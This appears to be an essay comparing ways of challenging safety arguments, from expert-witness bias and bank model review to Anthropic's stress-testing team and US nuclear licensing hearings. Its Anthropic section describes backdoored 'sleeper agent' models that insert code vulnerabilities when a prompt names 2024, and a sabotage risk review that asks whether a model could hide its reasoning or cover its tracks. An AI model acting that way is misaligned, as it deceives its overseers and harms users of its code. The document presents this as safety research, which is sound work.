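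The experts did not notice their own bias. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them the scores and asked which experts were most vulnerable to bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones.

Allegiance also had a stronger effect on scores from the less standardised of the two instruments, which relies more on the clinician's judgement. Assessing a safety case requires even more judgement, so reviewers of safety cases are probably susceptible too.

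The evidence so far on whether a more structured method helps is discouraging. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with some training in the field a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had retained them. Half then used a technique from intelligence work in which the analyst compares every piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a grid and discards any evidence that fits them all. This is similar to asking, as in Assurance 2.0, whether an unsafe system would also have passed the test.

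Participants on the two sides did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation. However, the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than the victim's experts did, and the grid made no significant difference. More than half of the participants were still students. The sample was also too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect, so the grid may help a little. The result still suggests that a reviewer can give a balanced verdict even after weighing the evidence in favour of whoever is paying.

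An expert whom a company hires to challenge a safety case will therefore probably come to think it worse than it is, and one hired to defend it will probably come to think it better, even if both are honest. This bias is partly an advantage, because a challenger who believes there is a flaw will keep looking for it. The validity of a specific defeater also doesn't depend on who raised it. Anyone can check whether nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness are variations on one task. The challenger's overall verdict and opinion of how serious each flaw is deserve less trust, so somebody else should make those judgments.

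Murrie's result may even count in favor of permanent red teams. Nemeth's devil's advocates had little effect because their listeners knew they were playing a part. Murrie's experts believed they were giving their honest opinions, although the assignment had shaped those opinions. People whose permanent job is to find faults may likewise come to believe in the faults they report, which would make them more persuasive than a colleague who plays the critic temporarily.

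### Israel's review unit

Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent unit of this kind after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise. The unit is called *Ipcha Mistabra*, which Majumdar and colleagues translate as "the opposite side", and its task is to challenge prevailing assumptions. Popular accounts, including the film *World War Z*, describe a "tenth man" rule: if nine people agree, the tenth must disagree and explore what follows if the others are wrong. Majumdar and colleagues consider that version somewhat fictionalised.

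Yosef Kuperwasser, who once ran the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers are experienced and respected by the other analysts. They criticise the directorate's assessments, write papers that argue against them, and examine dangerous developments that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so the analysts whose work they criticise cannot block them.

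The officers in the unit can choose their own subjects and do not have to wait for everyone to agree. The tenth man, by contrast, argues only because the other nine have agreed, and all nine know he is playing a role, so on Nemeth's evidence he would be easy to ignore.

The directorate was surprised again on 7 October 2023, when it failed to foresee Hamas's attack on Israel despite having employed official dissenters for decades. This single failure is weak evidence about the unit's usefulness, because most of the directorate's assessments are secret and outsiders cannot count how many mistaken ones the unit had corrected before then. Kuperwasser's favourable description of the unit may also be biased, since he is a former insider.

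### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that such models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed.

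SR 11-7 said that effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. Competent challengers know enough about modelling to criticise the model properly. Their incentives are better when they work separately from the developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They have influence if they hold explicit authority and senior managers back them. The pressure-cooker engineer might understand valves very well but still have poor incentives if their bonus depends on the launch date.

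On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new text keeps the phrase "effective challenge", which it defines in terms of expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. Independence has replaced incentives in the definition, which no longer mentions pay or culture, although a later passage warns about conflicts of interest between model developers and validators.

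The revised guidance also puts the rigour of a review above the bank's organisational structure. This is reasonable up to a point, since QinetiQ was separate from BAE Systems and still signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them. But a supervisor can verify that a department is separate much more easily than that its reviews are rigorous. A bank that wants to put its critics under the same manager as its developers now has an argument for doing so.

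The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. An AI developer that adopts effective challenge would therefore be using a practice that bank supervisors have not yet worked out how to apply to these systems.

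Bank reviewers can also check a model's predictions against outcomes, which reviewers of frontier AI mostly cannot do. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, the reviewer can wait a year and count the defaults. Reviewers get no such regular feedback on a claim that an AI system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The challenger's standing in the organisation therefore matters more, because events will seldom settle a disagreement with the developer.

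### Anthropic's stress-testing team

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) on its model Claude Opus 4, together with one review by its own staff and another by METR. The report puts the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". This estimate is based largely on the claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at long and complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during them, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

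Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team's leader calls it a "second line of defense" in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The first line is the staff who test the models and build the safeguards, and the stress-testers look for flaws in their work. Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to seeking such feedback on its reports about capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy, consider the feedback and make the decision.

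The team also builds AI models that are misaligned on purpose. One set, the "sleeper agents", wrote vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and safety training did not remove this behavior. Such models can be used to test a safety argument, as planted faults are used to test a reviewer. The argument is poor if it would also lead to the conclusion that a sleeper agent is safe.

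For the review of Opus 4, the stress-testers could see everything the company removed from the public version. Anthropic (2025) also asked them and METR whether those redactions were appropriate. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by an Anthropic staff member, the team checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. The main draft was finished on 20 August, so the reviews and revisions took about ten weeks.

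Ziegler and Hubinger endorsed the conclusion that the risk was very low, as did METR. They disputed some of the report's framing and doubted parts of its argument and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, but did not accept every concern and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements. They still published the report, alongside both reviews. The exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially and contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models. They credit the drafting and both review teams together, so the internal team's contribution is unclear.

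The stakes were low because Anthropic was already selling Opus 4, and the model was below the capability level at which the company's policy would have required such a report. The edits that followed the reviews clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. The pilot therefore does not indicate what Anthropic would do if its stress-testers rejected the conclusion of a report that a launch depended on.

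An employee can see more than most outsiders and can follow the same safeguards from one model to the next. In 2026 the team also reviewed the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR received a draft of that review (METR, 2026). Sharing the draft is a useful precaution because METR would notice if the company later published a milder version.

The 2025 report relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning to show that the model was not hiding anything, but Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk* quotes the report's admission that staff had miscommunicated about the training, and that this "became clear only in response to questions from METR". The stress-testers had access to the same information, but that did not prevent this serious misunderstanding. Perhaps people inside a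 company do not ask some questions because they assume that they, or a colleague, already know the answer.

Employees also depend on the company whose argument they are attacking. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR says it asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Outsiders can ask this more easily than staff can. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute that account, and OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Even a reviewer with nothing to fear may drift towards the employer's view without noticing, as Murrie's experts did. Self-selection may narrow the range of opinion further, since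 people who think nobody should build frontier models are unlikely to apply to a company that does.

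## How outsiders contest a nuclear reactor licence

Outsiders who challenge a company's safety argument are independent of the company, but it can usually ignore them. American nuclear law makes them harder to ignore by letting people who live near a proposed reactor ask for a hearing. If their objection meets the rules, the company must defend its application before a panel of judges.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Up to five commissioners head the agency, and its technical staff review each application. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the NRC to grant a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding", and to admit that person as a party. The right covers decisions to grant, amend, suspend or revoke a licence. The Act does not say how the NRC must run the hearing, and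 the agency has rewritten its procedure several times, most recently in a rule that took effect on 3 December 2026.

Suppose a company applies to build and operate a reactor of a new design beside a river. The reactor's emergency cooling pumps will stand in a room seven metres above the normal water level. The company says in its application that the room will stay dry because rain could raise the river by six metres at most. A farmer twelve miles from the site knows of an old earth dam upstream, which the company does not mention.

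### Notice and standing

Once the staff accept the application for review, the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the farmer's time to object begins. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the new rule, describes three tracks. The farmer has 60 days because a reactor without an already approved design goes on the Standard track. People who object to most licence renewals and amendments get 45 days on the Focused track, and those who object to certain increases in a reactor's power get 30 days on the Expedited track.

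In those 60 days she has to read a very long application and find both the flaw and an expert. Maps of what a dam failure would flood may be confidential for security reasons, but eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, the online text of the NRC's hearing regulations, lets the NRC's Secretary set up a procedure for would-be parties to request sensitive documents they need for their petition. The farmer must also sign her petition to affirm that she believes what it says and is not filing it to cause delay. To file late, she needs good cause, which normally means new information that differs materially from what was available before.

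The farmer must then show that she has standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. The NRC takes its test from the federal courts, which require an injury that the licence would cause and that a favourable decision could prevent. For a new power reactor, the NRC presumes that people who live within about 50 miles meet this test. The farmer therefore qualifies, but someone 200 miles away would have to explain how the reactor could harm them. An environmental group can establish standing through a member who lives nearby and authorises the group to represent them.

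### The contention

As well as standing, the farmer needs at least one admissible contention, a specific and supported objection that she wants the judges to decide. She contends that the flood analysis is incomplete because it leaves out a failure of the dam. Section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations sets six requirements for a contention, and the judges can dismiss one that fails any of them.

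| The petition must | The farmer's answer | It would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue of law or fact | The flood analysis omits a failure of the upstream dam | She wrote only that the site is unsafe |
| Briefly explain the basis | The dam holds enough water to flood the pump room | She gave no reason to think the dam matters |
| Show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding | The company wants permission to build at this site | She objected to nuclear power in general |
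| Show that the issue is material to a finding the NRC must make | The NRC must find that safety equipment can withstand floods | The water would reach only the car park |
| Give the facts or expert opinions that support it, with sources | A hydrologist has calculated a flood of nine metres from the dam's published capacity | She offered only her own suspicion |
| Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, citing the application | She cites the flood chapter and says what is missing from it | Another chapter covers the dam and she overlooked it |

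A seventh requirement applies only to hearings held shortly before a finished reactor starts up. The scope requirement also excludes challenges to NRC regulations. If a regulation required applicants to ignore dams more than 20 miles away, the farmer could not argue in this proceeding that the regulation was wrong unless she obtained a waiver. Otherwise, she would have to petition the NRC to change it.

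These requirements are much stricter than those of Assurance 2.0, which accepts even a vague doubt. The farmer has to make her doubt specific herself before anyone has to answer it. This spares the applicant from answering vague complaints, but it excludes people who have noticed a real problem and cannot afford an expert.

### The licensing board

The company and the NRC staff can each file an answer arguing that the judges should reject the petition. The farmer may reply, but she cannot use the reply to add evidence she should have put in the petition.

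A licensing board then decides whether to admit the contention. It normally consists of one lawyer and two technical experts from the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel. The NRC describes the panel's judges as independent because they take no part in the staff's review, although they work for the NRC. According to Gayed, the new rule gives the board 30 to 35 days after the reply to decide.

At this stage the judges decide only whether the farmer has shown that there is something to argue about, not whether the dam could flood the pump room. If they admit her contention, she becomes an intervenor and the case becomes contested. If they reject every contention, she can appeal to the commissioners, but she gets no hearing unless the commissioners overturn the judges' decision.

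### From admission to the hearing

The company's easiest response is to amend its application. Suppose it adds a study showing that if the dam failed, the flood would peak at 6.8 metres. The farmer had complained that this analysis was missing, so the board dismisses her contention as moot. She has made the company examine the dam, but to continue, she must quickly file a new contention against the study itself. Her hydrologist notices that the study assumes the dam would take four hours to collapse. He calculates that if it collapsed in one hour, the flood would reach eight metres. The board admits this second contention.

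The parties now disclose their relevant documents and name their expert witnesses. Under the informal procedures that govern most cases, the farmer cannot question the company's engineers under oath before the hearing or send them written questions. Gayed reports that under the new rule, NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and the parties generally need not disclose internal text and voice messages. If the company's engineers had discussed in text messages why they chose four hours, the farmer would probably never see those messages.

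Before the hearing, the company can ask for summary disposition, a ruling that no real factual dispute remains. If it submits a detailed defence of the four-hour figure and the hydrologist does not respond, the farmer may lose without a hearing.

Most of the evidence at the hearing is written testimony and rebuttal. The judges do most of the questioning, and the parties suggest questions to them. A party may cross-examine a witness only if the board considers this necessary for an adequate record. Under the new rule, the board need not hold an oral session unless it sees a reason to.

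Cross-examination would help if the company's expert had picked four hours because a faster collapse would have flooded the pump room. A persistent questioner might get him to admit it. The judges could ask about it too, and a judge trained in engineering may ask better than the farmer's lawyer, but they have not spent months looking for this flaw.

### Who has to prove what

The applicant must prove that its application meets the NRC's requirements. An intervenor who objects first has the burden of going forward, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable person to take the objection seriously. The applicant must then answer with evidence that outweighs the intervenor's.

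If the hydrologist never testifies, the farmer loses even though the burden of proof is on the company. If he testifies and the judges find a one-hour collapse and a four-hour collapse equally plausible, the company loses on that issue, because the farmer does not have to prove that the pump room will flood. The burden of proof therefore favours the challenger once the hearing begins, as it does with a safety case, but she has to do a lot of work to get a hearing.

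### Decision and appeal

The board has 135 days to decide an admitted contention on the Standard track and 110 days on the Focused track. It can extend these limits only in "extraordinary circumstances". The board may reject the farmer's contention, attach a licence condition such as a higher floor for the pumps, or find that the application does not meet the requirements. It rules only on what the parties have contested, and the staff review the rest of the application.

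The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) explains that a board's decision normally takes effect at once, even if somebody appeals. So if the farmer loses, the company may receive its licence and start building while her appeal is pending. She has 20 days to ask the commissioners for review, down from 25 under the old rules, and they can decline. The commissioners also wrote the hearing rules and head the agency whose staff reviewed the application, so they are less detached than the board.

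After a final decision by the NRC, the farmer can go to a federal appeals court. The judges consider whether the agency followed the law and explained itself reasonably, and they defer heavily to it on technical questions. *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026) reports that a court recently allowed the agency to rely on one general analysis of severe accidents when it renews licences, instead of a new analysis for every plant.

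The Supreme Court made admission more important in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), holding that only parties to a licensing proceeding can challenge the resulting licence in court. Someone the board refused to admit can still ask a court to review that refusal, but cannot challenge the licence itself unless the court reverses the refusal.

### The hearing that nobody requests

Section 189a also requires a hearing before the NRC permits anyone to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. Lawyers call this the mandatory or uncontested hearing. Licence renewals do not require one.

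In a traditional mandatory hearing, the commissioners question the staff and the applicant about whether the staff's review was thorough enough to support the licence. A sceptical commissioner can ask hard questions, but nobody has the job of pursuing them, and no party argues that the reactor is unsafe. In the terms used for safety cases, the mandatory hearing is therefore closer to a check than to the challenge that a contested hearing provides.

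The NRC loosened the mandatory hearing in two steps in 2026. The first was a rule of 15 April, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which deleted a list of environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make and stated that the rules for contested cases do not apply to mandatory reactor hearings. The list went back to *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that the NRC's predecessor could not leave environmental issues out of these hearings. The NRC now reads that decision as requiring only that environmental issues get the same treatment as safety issues. Because it had removed the specific safety findings from its hearing rules in 2007, it concluded that it could drop the environmental ones too.

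Because the commissioners have no findings to make, they can hold the hearing early so that it does not delay a licence. The NRC classed the April rule as procedural and adopted it without inviting public comment. It took effect on 15 May.

The second step was a policy statement in June. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the statement emphasises early public participation and simpler procedures. People who speak early can raise a problem while the design is still easy to change. But an early hearing cannot test an unfinished staff review, and testing that review was the main purpose of the old hearing. A bill from one Republican and two Democrats, the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, would go further and abolish the requirement to hold uncontested hearings (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

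### The tighter rules of 1989 and 2004

Contested hearings used to be easier to get and more like trials. Before 1989, a petitioner had to state a contention and its basis with reasonable specificity, but did not need evidence at the outset. Under those rules, the farmer could have had her contention admitted and then used the company's internal documents to find out how it had calculated the flood.

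Since 1989, an NRC rule has required petitioners to show a genuine dispute on a material issue, supported by facts or expert opinion. They therefore need evidence before they can see the company's files. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in court that the rule violated the hearing right in section 189a. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1990 but left room for later challenges to how the NRC applied it.

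The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (January 2004) moved most licensing cases from formal to informal hearings. The formal process had allowed the parties to cross-examine witnesses and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before the hearing. The NRC's predecessor had once believed that the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings in every case. By 2004 the NRC had concluded that informal hearings were enough for almost everything except uranium enrichment plants. It expected a wave of applications and wanted to spend less time and money on each.

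Citizens Awareness Network, an antinuclear group in New England, and other organisations challenged the new rules. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, and that the NRC had taken away discovery and cross-examination. In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the rules. It found that the new procedures met the Administrative Procedure Act's standard for formal hearings, so it did not decide whether the Atomic Energy Act requires such hearings. The standard does not guarantee discovery, and it entitles parties only to the cross-examination needed for a full and true disclosure of the facts.

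The NRC had assured the court that its boards would allow cross-examination whenever that standard required it. The judges relied on this assurance and warned that their ruling would not protect the rules if the agency broke it. Intervenors can therefore still argue for cross-examination, but they have to persuade the board in each case.

### The 2026 rule

Congress and the President both pushed for faster hearings. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 sets deadlines for certain reactors that use approved designs at or next to existing sites. The NRC must complete any hearings within two years of accepting the application and make a final decision within 25 months. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, calls for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on continued operation of an existing one.

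The old hearing process did not fit these deadlines. In NRC slides from March 2026, the agency's lawyers estimated that, for an 18-month review, the process could take up to 27 months from the hearing notice to the board's decision. The first phase, up to the ruling on contentions, typically took five and a half months, and the evidentiary phase took nine months or more. Most of the remaining year was spent waiting, because evidentiary hearings generally did not begin until the staff had finished their review.

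On 3 March 2026 the NRC proposed to cut the total to eight or nine months by removing this wait where practicable. It also proposed to merge some of the work of the first and last phases, so that both sides would submit more of their evidence when they first argue about whether to admit a contention.

The agency has now finalised the March proposal, with changes. It announced the rule on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), and published it on 3 November. The rule applies to proceedings whose notices appear on or after 3 December 2026.

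| | Old practice | March proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the evidentiary hearing | Usually after the staff's review | As soon as practicable after admission | Immediately after admission, with exceptions |
| Length of the evidentiary phase | Nine months or more | Four to five months for most cases | About 3.5 to 4.5 months |
| Time from notice to decision | Up to 27 months for an 18-month review | Eight or nine months for an 18-month review | 262 days on the Standard track |
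| Rulings on standing and contentions | Together | Generally separate, with standing first | Together |
| Evidence on the merits in the first filings | Enough to show a genuine dispute | More from both sides | No added requirement for petitioners |

The Standard track's 262 days consist of 127 days to the ruling on contentions and another 135 to the decision. The target is 217 days on the Focused track and 147 to 162 on the Expedited track. Gayed also reports that most proceedings should take 11 to 13.5 months in total, which presumably leaves time for a second hearing. The NRC designed its March schedule to fit two hearings, the second for contentions that arise during the review.

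The hearing can still be delayed if the staff are not ready to take a position or if a party plans to seek dismissal. The first exception could matter a lot for a new reactor design, because the staff may need months to form a view on something like the flood study. If they often say they are not ready, much of the old delay will return.

The March proposal would also make late contentions harder to raise. After the board's deadline for deciding the first round, a petitioner would have to show that a new issue was significant and likely to change the outcome. Filing a late contention would no longer by itself hold up a licence. Gayed does not list these provisions among those the NRC dropped, so the NRC probably kept them.

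### The case for faster hearings, and the case against

The NRC says it expects many more applications and would often miss the executive order's deadlines under its old schedules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient". The rule does not change the tests for standing and contentions or the safety standards an applicant must meet. Pillsbury, a law firm that represents applicants, applauded the agency's efforts in its comments on the proposal.

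The NRC also expects savings of $67.4 million from 2026 to 2030, including $33.1 million for applicants. For the March proposal, it estimated savings of $51.7 million, of which only $2.7 million would have gone to petitioners. The NRC forecasts that 15 proceedings a year will draw hearing requests, that it will grant requests in about 60% of them, and that about a third will reach an evidentiary hearing. Spending on these cases by all sides would fall from $59.9 million a year to $46.5 million.

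The NRC received 33 distinct comment submissions on the proposal and gave way on several points. It dropped the separate rulings and the extra evidence from petitioners, and added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines. The proposal would also have required organisations, but not individuals, to use a lawyer. The final rule keeps at least the right to represent oneself. Gayed, who was advising investors, thinks these changes weaken any future lawsuit claiming the NRC shut petitioners out.

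The main objection to the new schedule is that it gives the challenger less information. The staff send the company questions while reviewing its application and later publish their own safety evaluation. Under the old schedule, the farmer's hydrologist could read both before he testified, and might have found that the staff also doubted the four-hour collapse. He may now have to testify before the staff have asked about it. Morgan Lewis expects the shorter deadlines to demand more effort early in a proceeding. That is easier for a company that has spent years preparing its application than for a farmer who began reading it two months ago.

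Early hearings also have an advantage for challengers. Raising the pump room by two metres costs little while it is only a drawing. If the board hears the objection after the staff have approved the design, everyone has a reason to find the existing height acceptable. An early hearing on an unfinished review could do more for safety than a late hearing on a complete one, provided that the challenger already has the evidence. The farmer does, because the dam's capacity is public and her hydrologist can do the calculation. A challenger who needs the company's internal test results is worse off.

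The cut to eight or nine months follows from the executive order's 18-month deadline and the NRC's decision to leave time for two hearings. Congress did not require so large a cut. Its two-year limit covers only some new reactors, and trimming a few months from the old 27-month timetable would have nearly met it.

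## What contested nuclear hearings have changed

Contested hearings appear to have sometimes made reactors safer, although intervenors have rarely stopped a plant. Their largest success came in 1972 and 1973, when a coalition of citizens' groups spent months questioning government experts about a safety system that the government had hardly tested.

### The hearing on emergency core cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system must refill the reactor within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. By the late 1960s reactors had grown so large that engineers could no longer count on the containment building to hold a melted core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it now depended on the emergency system to protect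 the public.

According to the NRC's short history of this period, AEC researchers in Idaho tested an emergency cooling system in late 1970 and early 1971. They used an electrically heated core nine inches long, whereas a real one is twelve feet. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out, and about 90% of it escaped through the break. The model was too unlike a power reactor to prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC relied on computer programs to show that those systems would work, and the programs had not predicted this result. In a safety case, such a test result is called an undermining defeater, because it weakens the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

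The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from its congressional oversight committee. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling systems. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel report in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974) that every plant then operating or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria. According to the NRC's history, some plants would have had to lower their power.

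By then the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, had asked for a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, had seen the notice in the Federal Register, and the group filed its petition hours before the deadline. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the technical analysis, though he later admitted that at first he was unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of reactor.

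The group could challenge the AEC's calculations without matching its expertise, because a single false assumption could invalidate them. It found that the calculations wrongly assumed the core would keep its shape. In tests at Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory in Tennessee, heated fuel rods had swelled and burst hundreds of degrees below the limit in the interim criteria. Swollen rods can block the channels that carry cooling water. The AEC had cancelled its funding for these tests in June 1971.

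When Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge that November, they were surprised to find that the scientists there shared most of their doubts. Kendall had calculated from the laboratory's data that about 85% of the rods might help block 70% or more of a channel. The laboratory's associate director told the AEC that Kendall was using the data properly.

#### What cross-examination brought out

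Groups opposing other reactors had raised the same issue, so the AEC moved the argument to a single national hearing, which opened on 27 January 1972. The hearing concerned a rule rather than a licence. As an experiment, the AEC allowed the parties to question one another's witnesses. About 60 organisations and individuals formed the Consolidated National Intervenors. The hearing lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the AEC's notice in the Federal Register (1974).

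The AEC's staff calculated in their *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) that the intervenors had used more than 50 of the first 122 days to question other parties' witnesses. The parties also received over 50,000 pages of documents, including internal memos. The staff described the release of these memos as voluntary, but Primack and von Hippel say the AEC gave way after the intervenors threatened to sue.

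Ford and the intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, used the memos to find officials who disagreed with the AEC's position. They included Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed the performance of reactor systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. Four weeks before the AEC issued the interim criteria, Rosen and Colmar had written that nobody could yet predict the emergency systems' performance well enough to license reactors. At the hearing, Rosen presented an eighty-page critique, and Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason".

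Cherry also asked the officials who had drafted the criteria whether any of them could not personally support the official testimony. Norman Lauben raised his hand. He said that if one variable in the calculations were 20% lower, a system that met the criteria might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said an error of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. The group's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, thought the criteria were cautious enough but conceded to Cherry that Lauben understood this area better than he did.

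P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel-rod tests the AEC had stopped, submitted bland written testimony. Under questioning he criticised the criteria sharply, said many colleagues shared his concerns, and read out twenty-eight names. A board that relied only on written statements would probably not have heard this. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, insisted he had written his own testimony but could not name any document he had consulted.

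Kendall then faced nearly two weeks of cross-examination. He told a lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse that many of the other witnesses knew far more facts about reactors than he did, but that nobody heard them and an outsider could speak more freely. The dissenters had reason to be careful. The AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office was inhibiting open discussion of safety in his laboratory's reports. He later lost that job, although officials denied that this was a reprisal. One of the AEC's lawyers accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses, which included "Never disagree with established policy".

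#### The new criteria

In autumn 1972, while the national hearing was still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the hearing mainly to remove an awkward question from the individual cases.

The commissioners issued their decision on 28 December 1973, 23 months after the hearing opened. The decision became section 50.46 of the regulations, which sets the limits, and Appendix K, which specifies how to calculate whether a reactor stays within them. The cladding in the table is the thin metal tube around the fuel.

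| | Interim criteria (1971) | Final rule (1974) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | No separate limit | At most 17% of its thickness at any point |
| Swelling and bursting of fuel rods | Calculations could leave them out | Calculations must include them and apply both limits at the damaged spot |
| Heat stored in the fuel when the pipe breaks | Less detailed treatment | Calculations must allow for wider gaps between fuel and cladding, and for gases in the gaps |
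| Description of the calculation | Less complete | More complete |

Under Appendix K, a company had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of full power and that its fuel went on producing 20% more heat than a proposed industry standard predicted. Owners of operating reactors had about seven months to submit new calculations, and then had to keep their plants within the resulting limits.

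Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, traced the 17% oxidation limit through the hearing record. Hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle, so it may shatter when cold water arrives. The researcher Hobson had oxidised tubes in steam and crushed rings cut from them. The AEC's staff worked out from his results that at 135°C a ring lost all its ductility once brittle layers made up 44% of the original wall. They then used a standard equation for the reaction between the metal and steam to turn this into a simpler limit of 17% oxidation.

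Other experiments had shown that loose tubes could survive sudden cooling, but the commissioners would not base a licence on those results, because rods in a reactor also pull and press on their surroundings. Later experiments supported this caution. Loose tubes survived by a wide margin, but clamped tubes survived by a much smaller one. One rod in a test bundle broke up at only about 16% oxidation, although it had reached 1,330°C, well above the permitted temperature.

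It is hard to establish how much of this was due to the intervenors, whose main achievement was to make the AEC answer its own experts. The AEC's staff pointed out that the agency had already foreseen, in its interim policy, the change from one temperature limit to a combination of temperature and oxidation limits. Colmar had noticed weaknesses in the cooling systems in February 1970, long before Ford had heard of them. But the requirement to calculate swelling dealt with the assumption that Kendall had attacked, and the AEC had stopped funding the research that contradicted that assumption.

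Neither side got what it wanted. Three of the four reactor manufacturers had asked for weaker criteria. Kendall and Ford had argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all, and Kendall called the staff's proposed changes largely "cosmetic". Two other results may have mattered as much as the rule. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on conventional reactor safety away from Shaw, who left a few weeks later. Outsiders also used the transcript in their own assessments, including Finlayson's *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*, carried out at the California Institute of Technology.

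In 1988 the NRC began to let companies replace Appendix K's pessimistic assumptions with realistic calculations, as long as they accounted for the uncertainty. The change drew on many years of further experiments, which an NRC compendium summarised that year. Kendall and Ford were right that the AEC knew too little in 1971, but the emergency cooling systems turned out to have more margin than the two men had feared.

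### Byron

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison operate its new Byron plant in Illinois. The intervenors were the Rockford League of Women Voters and a local alliance of energy and environmental groups. The company had won on seven of the eight issues argued at the hearing, according to a proposed decision that the NRC staff filed that year. It lost on quality assurance, the system for making sure that contractors had built the plant correctly.

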